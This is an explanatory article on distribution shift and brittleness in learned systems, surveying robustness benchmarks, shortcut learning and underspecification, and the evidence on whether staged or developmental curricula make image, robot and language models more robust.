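# Brittleness, distribution shift and developmental curricula: does staged training make learned systems robust?

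## Distribution shift and staged training explained

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. An image classifier, for example, is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the formula gives the right label for most pictures in a collection. Such classifiers often do very well on new pictures from the same collection and much worse on pictures from elsewhere, even when a person would hardly notice the difference. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on.

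Staged training, or a curriculum, is one proposed remedy for brittleness. The trainer changes the data or tasks over time following a plan, often from easy to hard. A developmental curriculum bases that plan on how a child's senses, body or experience mature. Researchers disagree about whether the stages themselves help. Some attribute any benefit to the variety of the data, whatever its order, and others suspect that a poor early stage can do lasting damage.

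### Why low training error promises little elsewhere

Training needs a number to push down. A loss function supplies one by scoring how wrong each prediction is, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a sample of n examples:

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input (a picture, say), yᵢ is the correct answer ("cat") and f(xᵢ) is the system's prediction. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, as *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains. Engineers actually want a low risk, which is the average loss over everything the source could produce, including pictures nobody collected. The empirical risk on a large random sample from that source is a usable estimate of the risk. Because a system can memorise its training pictures, engineers also hold some pictures back from training and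 test on them.

Such a test measures in-distribution performance, meaning performance on data from the same source, and nothing else. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the same-source assumption as a contract that real use often breaks. If P is the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution in use, then

risk under Q = risk under P + Δ(P→Q)

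where Δ is the price of changing distributions. This is bookkeeping, since Δ is by definition whatever is left over. But it does locate the trouble: training can drive the risk under P almost to zero without putting any limit on Δ.

More data from the original distribution doesn't help much either. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error of ordinary training under shift, and the bound has three parts. The first grows with the distance between the original and shifted distributions. The second reflects any difference in the best achievable loss on each. The third is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many examples halves it but leaves the other two parts unchanged. A given system may do much better than this upper bound, but the bound does not guarantee that it will.

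Distribution shift can't be solved without some assumption about how the new data relate to the old. The textbook chapter gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay exactly the same but every "cat" is now labelled a "dog". No system could predict that change from its training data, however it was trained. Any claim that staged training, or any other method, makes a system robust therefore depends on such an assumption.

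### Three kinds of shift

The standard classification sorts distribution shifts by which part of the relation between inputs and answers has changed. Here p denotes probabilities in the training data, q denotes probabilities in use, and p(y | x) is the probability of answer y given input x. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on shift in language technology, expresses each kind as a one-line change from p to q.

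In *covariate shift* the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same:

p(x) p(y | x) → q(x) p(y | x)

A classifier learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs and then meets cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.

In *label shift* the answers become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each answer look as they always did:

p(x | y) p(y) → p(x | y) q(y)

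For example, if a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, a diagnostic system trained when the disease was rare will underestimate the probability that a patient has it.

In *concept shift* the relation between input and answer changes:

p(x) p(y | x) → p(x) q(y | x)

Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the right word for the same drink depends on where the speaker lives.

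The scheme is older than today's large models, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of models that learn from very broad data, still uses it. The survey notes that these models can also make unacceptable errors under distribution shift.

Naming a type of shift is easier than verifying it. The textbook chapter describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or exercise, without learning anything about the disease. This is nominally covariate shift. The standard correction weights each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that inputs common in use but rare in training count for more. It fails where p(x) is zero, as it was for healthy older men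 here, because there are no training examples to weight.

The right remedy depends on the kind of shift. Training on a wider range of inputs can plausibly help with covariate shift by including inputs for which p(x) was zero. It does little for concept shift, which requires new labels because the old ones are out of date.

### Robustness to what?

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define the robustness of a learned system as a relation in which a target, such as the system's accuracy, stays stable within a stated tolerance when something else changes within a stated range. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, study the robustness requirement in the European Union's AI Act and reduce this to two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". They conclude that robustness is not a fixed property of a system.

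Here, robustness means how well performance holds up under a stated kind of distribution shift. An X-ray classifier may be robust to a new brand of scanner but fail when the patients are younger. Brittleness is a large loss of performance under a shift that seems small or irrelevant to people. Freiesleben and Grote mention a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that matched certified specialists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the clinics had taken them in poor light. In-distribution scores give little warning of brittleness. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a detector of machine-written text on nine of ten domains of writing and tested it on the remaining one. Whichever domain was left out, the detector fell well short of its in-distribution performance.

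Some distribution shifts, such as poor light in a clinic, are unintended, but in an adversarial attack someone searches for the input that does the most harm. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the best-known example, a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a classifier report a speed limit. Hornischer reasonably counts such attacks as artificial distribution shifts, but robustness to them is measured differently. Under ordinary shift, the measure is the average loss over the new data. Under attack, it is the largest loss the attacker can find among all inputs within some small distance of the original. A system with a very low average loss can still have a very high worst-case loss. Freiesleben and Grote report that defences tend to work only against certain attacks and may reduce accuracy on ordinary data. Evidence that a curriculum helps with fog or blur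 therefore doesn't show that it helps against adversarial attacks.

### A score, a pace and an order

Training in stages is older than the term "curriculum learning". *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) traces it to early work in which a controller learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, practising on long, light poles before short, heavy ones. In 1993 the linguist Jeffrey Elman argued for "starting small" when teaching grammar to neural networks, and in 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed curriculum learning as a general method. Under their strict definition, the trainer reweights the full training distribution at each step, the spread of the data (its entropy) must keep growing, no example's weight may decrease, and the last step must use the full distribution itself. Later researchers gradually dropped these conditions, and some now use "curriculum learning"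 for any planned change in how a system trains.

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) offers a more practical recipe with three ingredients: a scoring function, a pacing function and an order. The scoring function gives each example a difficulty, such as the loss of a model already trained on the same data, or the point in training after which a model always gets the example right. The pacing function g(t) sets how many examples are available at step t. It might start with a fifth of the data and reach the whole set four fifths of the way through training. The order can be easiest first, hardest first (an anti-curriculum) or random. The procedure arranges the examples in the chosen order and trains on the first g(t) of them, increasing g(t) as training continues.

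In this recipe, the random-order version draws from a small set that grows during training, whereas ordinary training draws from the whole data set from the first step. If a curriculum beats ordinary training, the cause could therefore be the easy-to-hard order or just the growing set. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing the curriculum with a *shuffled control*, a run that uses the same data in random order and grows the set at the same pace.

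The easy-to-hard recipe also doesn't specify what happens to the easy examples once the hard ones are introduced. In *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026) examined 107 curriculum strategies from 90 papers on language processing and found that the same label covered very different schedules. Most keep the easy examples, while others drop them, so that each example belongs to a single stage. Both kinds run from easy to hard, but by the end one system is training on all the examples and the other on only the hardest.

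### Four practices called curricula

The classic form of staged training is *easy examples first*. The set of training examples is fixed and only their order changes, so the fair comparison is simply training on the same examples in shuffled order.

*Degraded input that sharpens* is the form of staged training closest to infancy. A network sees blurred pictures first and clear ones later, much as a newborn's sight starts out blurry. But blurring also adds new pictures to the training data, and the network may cope better with blur just because it has practised on it. Toborek and colleagues raise this worry about curricula that alter their examples, and ask for a baseline that includes the altered examples too. Here, the baseline would be a network that gets the same blurred and clear pictures mixed together from the start. A comparison with a network that never saw blurred pictures cannot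 show whether the order mattered.

Systems that learn to act are often trained on *a widening range of environments*. A simulated robot might first walk on floors with nearly the same friction, then on floors ranging from ice to rubber. The obvious comparison is a robot that gets the full range from the start, but it sees a different mix of floors, because the staged robot spends much more of its time on ordinary ones. An exact shuffled control would present every floor the staged robot met, in random order.

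*Tasks chosen to suit the learner's current skill* follow no fixed plan. Software tracks the learner's progress and picks the next task, for example the one on which the learner is improving fastest. Wang and colleagues give a good reason for doing this in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. A beginner may almost never earn a reward on a hard task, and so has almost nothing to learn from. This is a reason to expect a curriculum to make a task learnable, but not to expect the resulting skill to be robust. The shuffled control is also awkward here, because an experimenter can record the chosen tasks and give them to a second learner in random order, but they were chosen to suit the first learner's progress.

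### Domain randomisation, forgetting and replay

*Domain randomisation* is the main rival to staging in robotics. Real robots are slow and expensive to train, so engineers train in simulation, but every simulator gets some of the physics wrong. For example, simulators often underestimate friction, and the robot's motor commands then turn out too weak to get it moving. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) reviews domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulator at random so that reality falls somewhere within the range covered. They vary masses, friction, motor delays and sensor noise, as well as colours, lighting and camera position if the system uses cameras. They usually draw new values at the start of each practice run. Engineers have to judge how much variation to use, since too little doesn't help and too much makes learning fail.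 The method doesn't require stages, because the whole range can be there from the beginning. When engineers widen the range step by step, they are combining domain randomisation with a curriculum, and a success could be due to either.

Training in stages carries a risk that mixing the tasks avoids. When a network trains on one task and then on another, the second round of training can overwrite the weights that the first task depended on. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the resulting rapid loss of earlier knowledge, known as *catastrophic forgetting*, which psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. It happens because training lowers the average loss on the current sample. Once the old examples have left that sample, mistakes on them no longer add to the loss, so training no longer preserves the old skill.

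The usual remedy for forgetting is *replay*, which means mixing data from earlier stages into later ones. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) compares it to a person reviewing old material. In a small experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replaying text that the model had generated itself eliminated forgetting, and the paper concludes that a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones as long as the loss still includes past data. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that even a small share of old data helps. But *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that forgetting can occur even when training still includes all the old data. In its mathematical model, task order then matters, and it helps to start with the tasks whose useful pattern stands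 out most clearly from the noise.

Replay also makes the difference between staged and mixed training a matter of degree. A schedule with no replay is the most strictly staged and the most prone to forgetting. The more old data each stage includes, the more the later stages resemble ordinary mixed training. Anyone who reports that a curriculum worked or failed therefore needs to report how much old data it kept.

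A fair test of staged training would start two systems from the same initial weights and show them the same examples, including blurred pictures and unusual floors, the same number of times. One system would get the examples in stages and the other would get them mixed together. The test would then measure which system performs better under distribution shift.

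## How learned systems fail outside their training data

Comparing a staged training schedule with a mixed one requires tests that learned systems can fail and a way to score the failures. Researchers working on image classifiers built several of the standard tests between 2018 and 2020.

### A second ImageNet test set

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. For almost ten years, researchers had ranked image classifiers by their accuracy on the same ImageNet test pictures, and they might have tuned the classifiers to fit those pictures and little else. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) investigated this by building a new test set with the original procedure. The researchers again took photographs from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period. Workers on the same crowdsourcing platform checked the labels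 under the original instructions, and the researchers sampled 10,000 of the checked photographs.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier went from 83% to 72%, which undid about five years of progress. People do about equally well on the two sets, as Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, point out. The classifiers kept almost the same ranking, though, and a straight line predicts their new accuracy (in percent) from their old:

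new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The newest classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than the old ones. This counts against tuning as the cause of the drop, because the newest classifiers had come out of the most tuning and should then have lost the most. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by testing only on the easiest of their candidate pictures. It is hard to think of a milder distribution shift, yet accuracy still fell by more than ten points.

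### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created the ImageNet-C test by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test pictures, including noise, snow, fog, compression and four sorts of blur, each at five levels of severity. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, partly because networks trained on one type of blur in an earlier experiment did not generalize to other types. Training that starts with blurred pictures comes close to breaking this rule, since blur is among the test corruptions.

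Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark scores a classifier relative to AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If E(s,c) is the classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, then its corruption error on c is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c)

The average over all 15 corruptions, multiplied by 100, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network and a common standard in experiments, scored 76.7, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged pictures. On clean pictures it made only 55% as many (it got 23.9% of them wrong, against AlexNet's 43.5%). A second measure, the relative mCE, subtracts each network's error on clean pictures before dividing, so it counts only the errors the damage added. By this measure ResNet-50 was no more robust than AlexNet and perhaps less.

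Other papers report the plain average error without dividing it by AlexNet's, so a corruption error of 60 may mean that a classifier got 60% of the pictures wrong or that it made 60% as many errors as AlexNet. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives both figures and notes that research groups have prepared the pictures in slightly different ways. For both reasons, corruption errors are only safe to compare within a single paper.

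### Shape bias

Damaged pictures show that a classifier fails but give little idea of what it was relying on. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which two cues disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to four networks, who had to choose one of 16 categories. The shape bias is

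shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks. Most of these networks classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The measure excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a network can have a high shape bias and still be wrong most of the time.

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It also performed better than the ordinary network on almost every distortion they tested, although it had not been trained on any of them. It did worse on blur. A higher shape bias therefore does not guarantee robustness to blur, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to get both from blurry early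 training.

Training only on the repainted pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets together brought it back to 74.6%, and a final round of training on ordinary pictures raised it to 76.7%. This last method has two stages, but the second also added training on ordinary pictures, so the gain doesn't show that the order helped.

### X-rays from another hospital

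Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained and tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They scored the networks by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. A network trained on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health scored 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

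The reason was probably that 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of the NIH ones. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861, and a network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, performance carried over to Indiana. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the score at the training hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

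The network trained on pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai data alone. The usual summary of this study, that the network failed elsewhere, is therefore a little too harsh. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so these figures are uncertain and the differences may not be real. But pooling seems to have inflated the network's score at the hospitals it trained on more than it harmed performance elsewhere.

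### Shortcuts and underspecification

The X-ray network had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not after the shift. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many apparently unrelated failures have this cause. For example, a classifier may recognise cows on grass but fail to recognise one on a beach, because it relied on the grass in its training images.

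Geirhos and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by at least three rules, using shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). A simple network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. Nothing in the training data favours shape over location, although people expect the network to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger collections solve the problem, since cows stand on grass in those as well and a network can still rely on the background. The network's design also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the whole picture, could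 not have used location here.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two situations that both tend to be called "shortcuts". In the first, a misleading feature improves the score on the training distribution. In one set of photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they thought were cancerous, so a classifier has to use the ink to get the best possible score. Every well-trained classifier would then fail in the same way on unmarked skin. In the second situation, called *underspecification*, robust and fragile solutions score equally well, and training returns one of them more or less by accident.

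Training the same system repeatedly, changing only the random seed that sets things like the initial weights, can reveal differences that a standard test misses. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 this way. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on brightened pictures, so the effect depends on the type of shift. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not usefully predict how well it would do on altered ones. Ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

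If a shortcut improves the training score and the last stage of a staged curriculum uses the full data, that stage still rewards the shortcut, whatever the earlier stages were. Curricula are more promising when several solutions score equally well, because an early stage could then steer the network towards a robust solution, though it could also steer it towards a fragile one. The random seed also affects which solution the network learns, so a difference between one staged run and one mixed run may be due only to chance.

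### When accuracy rises on both sides of a shift

Accuracy before a distribution shift is still a good guide to accuracy after it when the classifiers differ by more than their random seeds. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and plotted each one's accuracy before a shift against its accuracy afterwards. They used a probit scale, on which going from 98% to 99% covers more distance than going from 50% to 51%. On many shifts the points lie almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation on the re-collected ImageNet and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Training for longer, changing the size of the model or using more data from the same source moved models along the line but not off it.

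Higher accuracy on a new test set does not by itself show that a training method improves robustness. Suppose a curriculum raises a classifier's accuracy on the original ImageNet test from 76% to 80%. The linear relationship that Recht and colleagues found between accuracy on the original and new test sets predicts a rise from about 64% to 69% on the new one. A researcher who looked only at the new test set would report that the curriculum had made the classifier more robust, even though its higher accuracy on the original test already predicts the whole gain.

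Taori and colleagues proposed *effective robustness* to separate the two:

ρ = accuracy after the shift − β(accuracy before the shift)

Here β is the line fitted to models with ordinary training, so ρ measures how far a model lies above that line. In the example above, ρ is zero. In the paper's illustration, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate after the shift, although it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5.

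A method can also raise effective robustness (ρ) by lowering a model's ordinary accuracy. A second measure, *relative robustness*, is therefore needed. It is the accuracy after the shift with the method minus the accuracy after the shift without it. On one test of neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning that the training made them less accurate after the shift.

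In tests of 204 classifiers under 213 conditions, training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural shifts, and it did not do so reliably. On shifts between data sets, the best models trained this way were one or two percentage points more accurate than their standard test accuracy predicted, while one trained on 300 million images was slightly less accurate than predicted. Robustness to artificially corrupted images was also a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. A curriculum that reduces errors on corrupted images may therefore do nothing for a classifier that is moved to a new hospital.

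The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data has exceptions, some of them severe. Miller and colleagues found one in Camelyon17, a set of images of breast cancer tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Using the same images, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of ten trained networks for between one and ten passes through the data. Among versions of a single network, those that did better on the familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. Earlier researchers had missed this because they compared models at one fixed length of training and put all the networks on one plot. Teney, Oh and colleagues found similar patterns, to varying degrees,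 in four of five other data sets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship.

In such cases, choosing the version with the best in-distribution accuracy, as most researchers do, can mean rejecting the most robust one. A staged run and a mixed run may be most robust at different times in training, so the stopping rule can determine which of them looks robust.

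A good average can also hide a model's failures on unfamiliar data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 1,800 models on chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital. Across the whole set, the correlation between the models' accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, it was −0.60. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second.

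The researchers used a program to search for images that would lower the correlation, so the subset was not a natural group. This is a reason to doubt the result, but they checked it on models not used in the search, and neither random subsets nor the most difficult images gave a negative correlation. In a set of photographs, cartoons and sketches, the search found a subset with a clearly negative correlation, but it contained only 6% of the images. The X-ray result therefore seems real, though the problem may be much smaller in other data.

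### Failures in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers now lose less accuracy on images with simple damage than they once did. The improvement was already clear in 2020, when D'Amour and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and a larger network that had first trained on 300 million images. The larger network correctly classified 55.5% of heavily pixelated images, against 19.7% for ResNet-50. However, copies of the larger network still differed from one another much more on damaged images than on ordinary ones.

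Shifts between groups of patients have been harder to remove, even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a system for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic. Its AUC was 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which overlapped with the first but continued for almost another year.

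Shortcuts also persist in newer kinds of models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) further trained two models that answer questions about pictures, using cases with misleading cues. As the share of such cases in the training set grew, the models did better on new misleading cases but worse on ordinary questions, so they may have replaced one shortcut with another. *SpurAudio* (2026) found that sound classifiers that learn from a handful of examples rely on background noise. It is also hard to check whether a repair has worked. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), repaired models scored much higher on validation data, which researchers use to choose between versions of a model, than on the final test. For most of the data sets, the validation data had only two examples of each rare group, few enough for a model to get right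 by luck.

The clearest recent evidence comes from robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Many of these models succeed on over 95% of the tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing one thing at a time, such as the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. The success rate of one model, π₀, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera's viewpoint changed and to 6.6% when the arm's starting position changed.

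By October 2026, newer models were doing much better on the same tests without extra training on the changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% overall for the ABot-M0 model, and *E0.5* (2026) reports 88.8% for the E0.5 model.

| Model | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | Fei and colleagues |
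| ABot-M0 | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | *RoboSeed* |
| E0.5 | 84.4% | 83.7% | 98.5% | *E0.5* |

Lighting is now almost no problem for the best of these models. Camera position and starting position remain the weak points, although E0.5 has closed most of the gap. Progress is uneven. In *LIBERO-MOR* (November 2026), the robot model GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 63% of the time with a small camera shift and 29% with a large one. Errors in the gripper's reported position cut its success rate from 59.5% to 16.5%, while changes in brightness had little effect.

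Rewording an instruction seems to do little harm, but this can be because the model ignores the instruction. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, models usually still went for the soup. GR00T-N1.7's success rate also held steady under paraphrase, at around 61%, but it fell to 42.5% under heavy misspelling, so the model must have been making some use of the text.

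Training on one kind of variation doesn't necessarily protect against another. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested nine models under eleven changes to the robot's hardware and setup, and found that training on visual changes did not help with faults that don't change the camera image. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, found that even robot models with broad earlier training fail on many new tasks unless they first see a demonstration. After one demonstration and some practice, these models largely kept their robustness to changes in appearance and wording, but situations that required a new way of handling objects remained difficult.

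Language models can learn shortcuts from their training text. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives the example that if 90% of the preferred answers in the training data happen to contain a date, a model may learn to put dates in its answers. The averaging problem also occurs in text. Salaudeen and colleagues tested 710 older language models, from BERT to GPT-2, on spotting toxic comments about unfamiliar groups of people. They found a subset of about half the comments on which the models with better ordinary accuracy tended to do worse.

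In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to work out a polynomial from example points. The training polynomials had coefficients between −1 and 1. Within that range the networks were almost perfect, with an average squared error of about 0.00001 on straight lines. The error rose to 0.62 when the range was three times as wide and to 27 when it was ten times as wide. Ordinary least-squares fitting is exact at all three ranges.

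Part of the cause is a standard final layer that rescales the network's internal signals and so limits how large its answer can be, whatever the order of the training data. Networks trained without the layer still failed outside the training range, and so did networks that trained for longer, on wider ranges or with a curriculum. These changes affected the size of the errors but not their pattern. The networks were small and had seen only polynomials, so the result is weak evidence of how a large language model would do on the same problem. It does show that some failures under shift come from the network's design, which a better training schedule cannot change.

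## The case that staged training makes systems robust

Supporters of staged training think what a network learns first shapes what it relies on later. If they are right, a good first stage could steer a network away from shortcuts. The early work on teaching machines like children aimed instead to get them to learn difficult things at all.

### From a child machine to "starting small"

Turing (1950) wanted a computer to imitate a person in conversation well enough to fool a questioner. He guessed that about sixty programmers could write the program in fifty years if they wasted nothing. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's mind was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so the first program would be easy to write. An experimenter could teach one child machine, see how well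 it learned, and then try another. Turing saw education mainly as a way to save programming, and he didn't suggest that a particular order of lessons would make the adult machine more robust.

*Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) describes a network that learned only if its training came in stages. The network received sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. Its internal state was fed back as an extra input at each step, which gave it a memory. The sentences came from a small artificial language with clauses inside clauses. In "the boys who the girl chases see the dog", for example, "chases" has to agree with "girl", and "see" with the more distant "boys". When Elman trained the network on the whole language from the start, it made mistakes even on its training sentences.

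Elman then split the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share of complex ones rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and finally 100%. This time the network learned the grammar and performed well on new sentences. Both the failure and the success recurred with different starting weights, network designs and training settings.

Elman pointed out that children don't get such a sequence. They hear full adult speech from the beginning, while their memory and attention span grow. In a second experiment he therefore used the whole language throughout and let the network's memory grow. At first he wiped the feedback after every three or four words, so the network could learn only from short stretches of a sentence. He then lengthened these stretches in steps. The first phase took 12 passes through the sentences instead of five, but the final performance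 was just as good. Elman also mentioned that networks learn some problems best from the whole data set at once. A network that starts with only part of the data may settle on a wrong rule and get stuck there.

Other researchers could not confirm that starting small was necessary. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained the same kind of network on languages resembling natural ones and found that it didn't need simplified sentences first. Holding back the complex sentences often made learning worse. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, also questioned the theory that had made starting small attractive. Children seem to get few corrections, and a 1967 proof by E. M. Gold implies that no learner could master most of the interesting kinds of language from correct examples alone. Elman had offered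 the child's immaturity as part of the explanation for how children learn anyway. Rohde and Plaut replied that the proof doesn't apply if sentences occur at random with stable probabilities, which is a common assumption.

Elman's result may therefore depend on details of his set-up, even though he repeated the experiment. It is also weak evidence about robustness, because his new sentences came from the same artificial language as the training sentences.

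### An easier version of the same problem

In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave a more general reason to expect curricula to work. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point on the ground is one setting of the weights. Training moves downhill, and it can stop in a shallow valley when a deeper one lies elsewhere. Continuation methods, an older idea from mathematics, address this problem by first minimizing a smoothed version of the loss. Let C_λ(θ) be a family of loss functions of the weights θ, where C₀ is very smooth and C₁ is the loss the trainer wants to minimize. The method finds the minimum of C₀, raises λ slightly, moves to the nearest minimum of the new landscape, and repeats this until λ = 1. The smooth landscape has few valleys, so the search is more likely to begin in a good region. In a curriculum, training on easy examples first serves the same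 purpose as the smoothing.

This is a reason to expect faster learning or a lower training loss, neither of which guarantees good performance under distribution shift. To argue for robustness, a supporter also needs a reason to think that the valley where training begins contains features that still work after a shift, and research on infant vision offers one.

### What newborns see

In a review, Maurer and Lewis (2001) report that a newborn's visual acuity is about 40 times worse than an adult's, mostly because the retina is immature. Acuity improves fivefold in the first six months and reaches the adult level at about six years. Newborns also see little contrast or colour.

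Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, argue that the blurry vision infants start with and later outgrow is useful. Blur removes the fine details of a face, such as the eyelashes, but leaves the overall arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth, so a visual system that starts with blurred images has to combine information from a wide area. One that starts with sharp images can rely on small details and may never learn to use the arrangement.

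The researchers tested this idea on a convolutional network that learned to recognise faces. The National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018) describes three training schedules: blurred pictures followed by sharp ones, sharp pictures followed by blurred ones, and sharp pictures only. Even a short blurred stage enlarged the network's receptive fields, the patches of a picture that its detectors respond to, and they stayed large when sharp pictures followed. The network that started with blur performed best over a range of blur levels. The one that ended with blur did worse, although it had seen the same pictures, and the one that saw only sharp pictures did worst.

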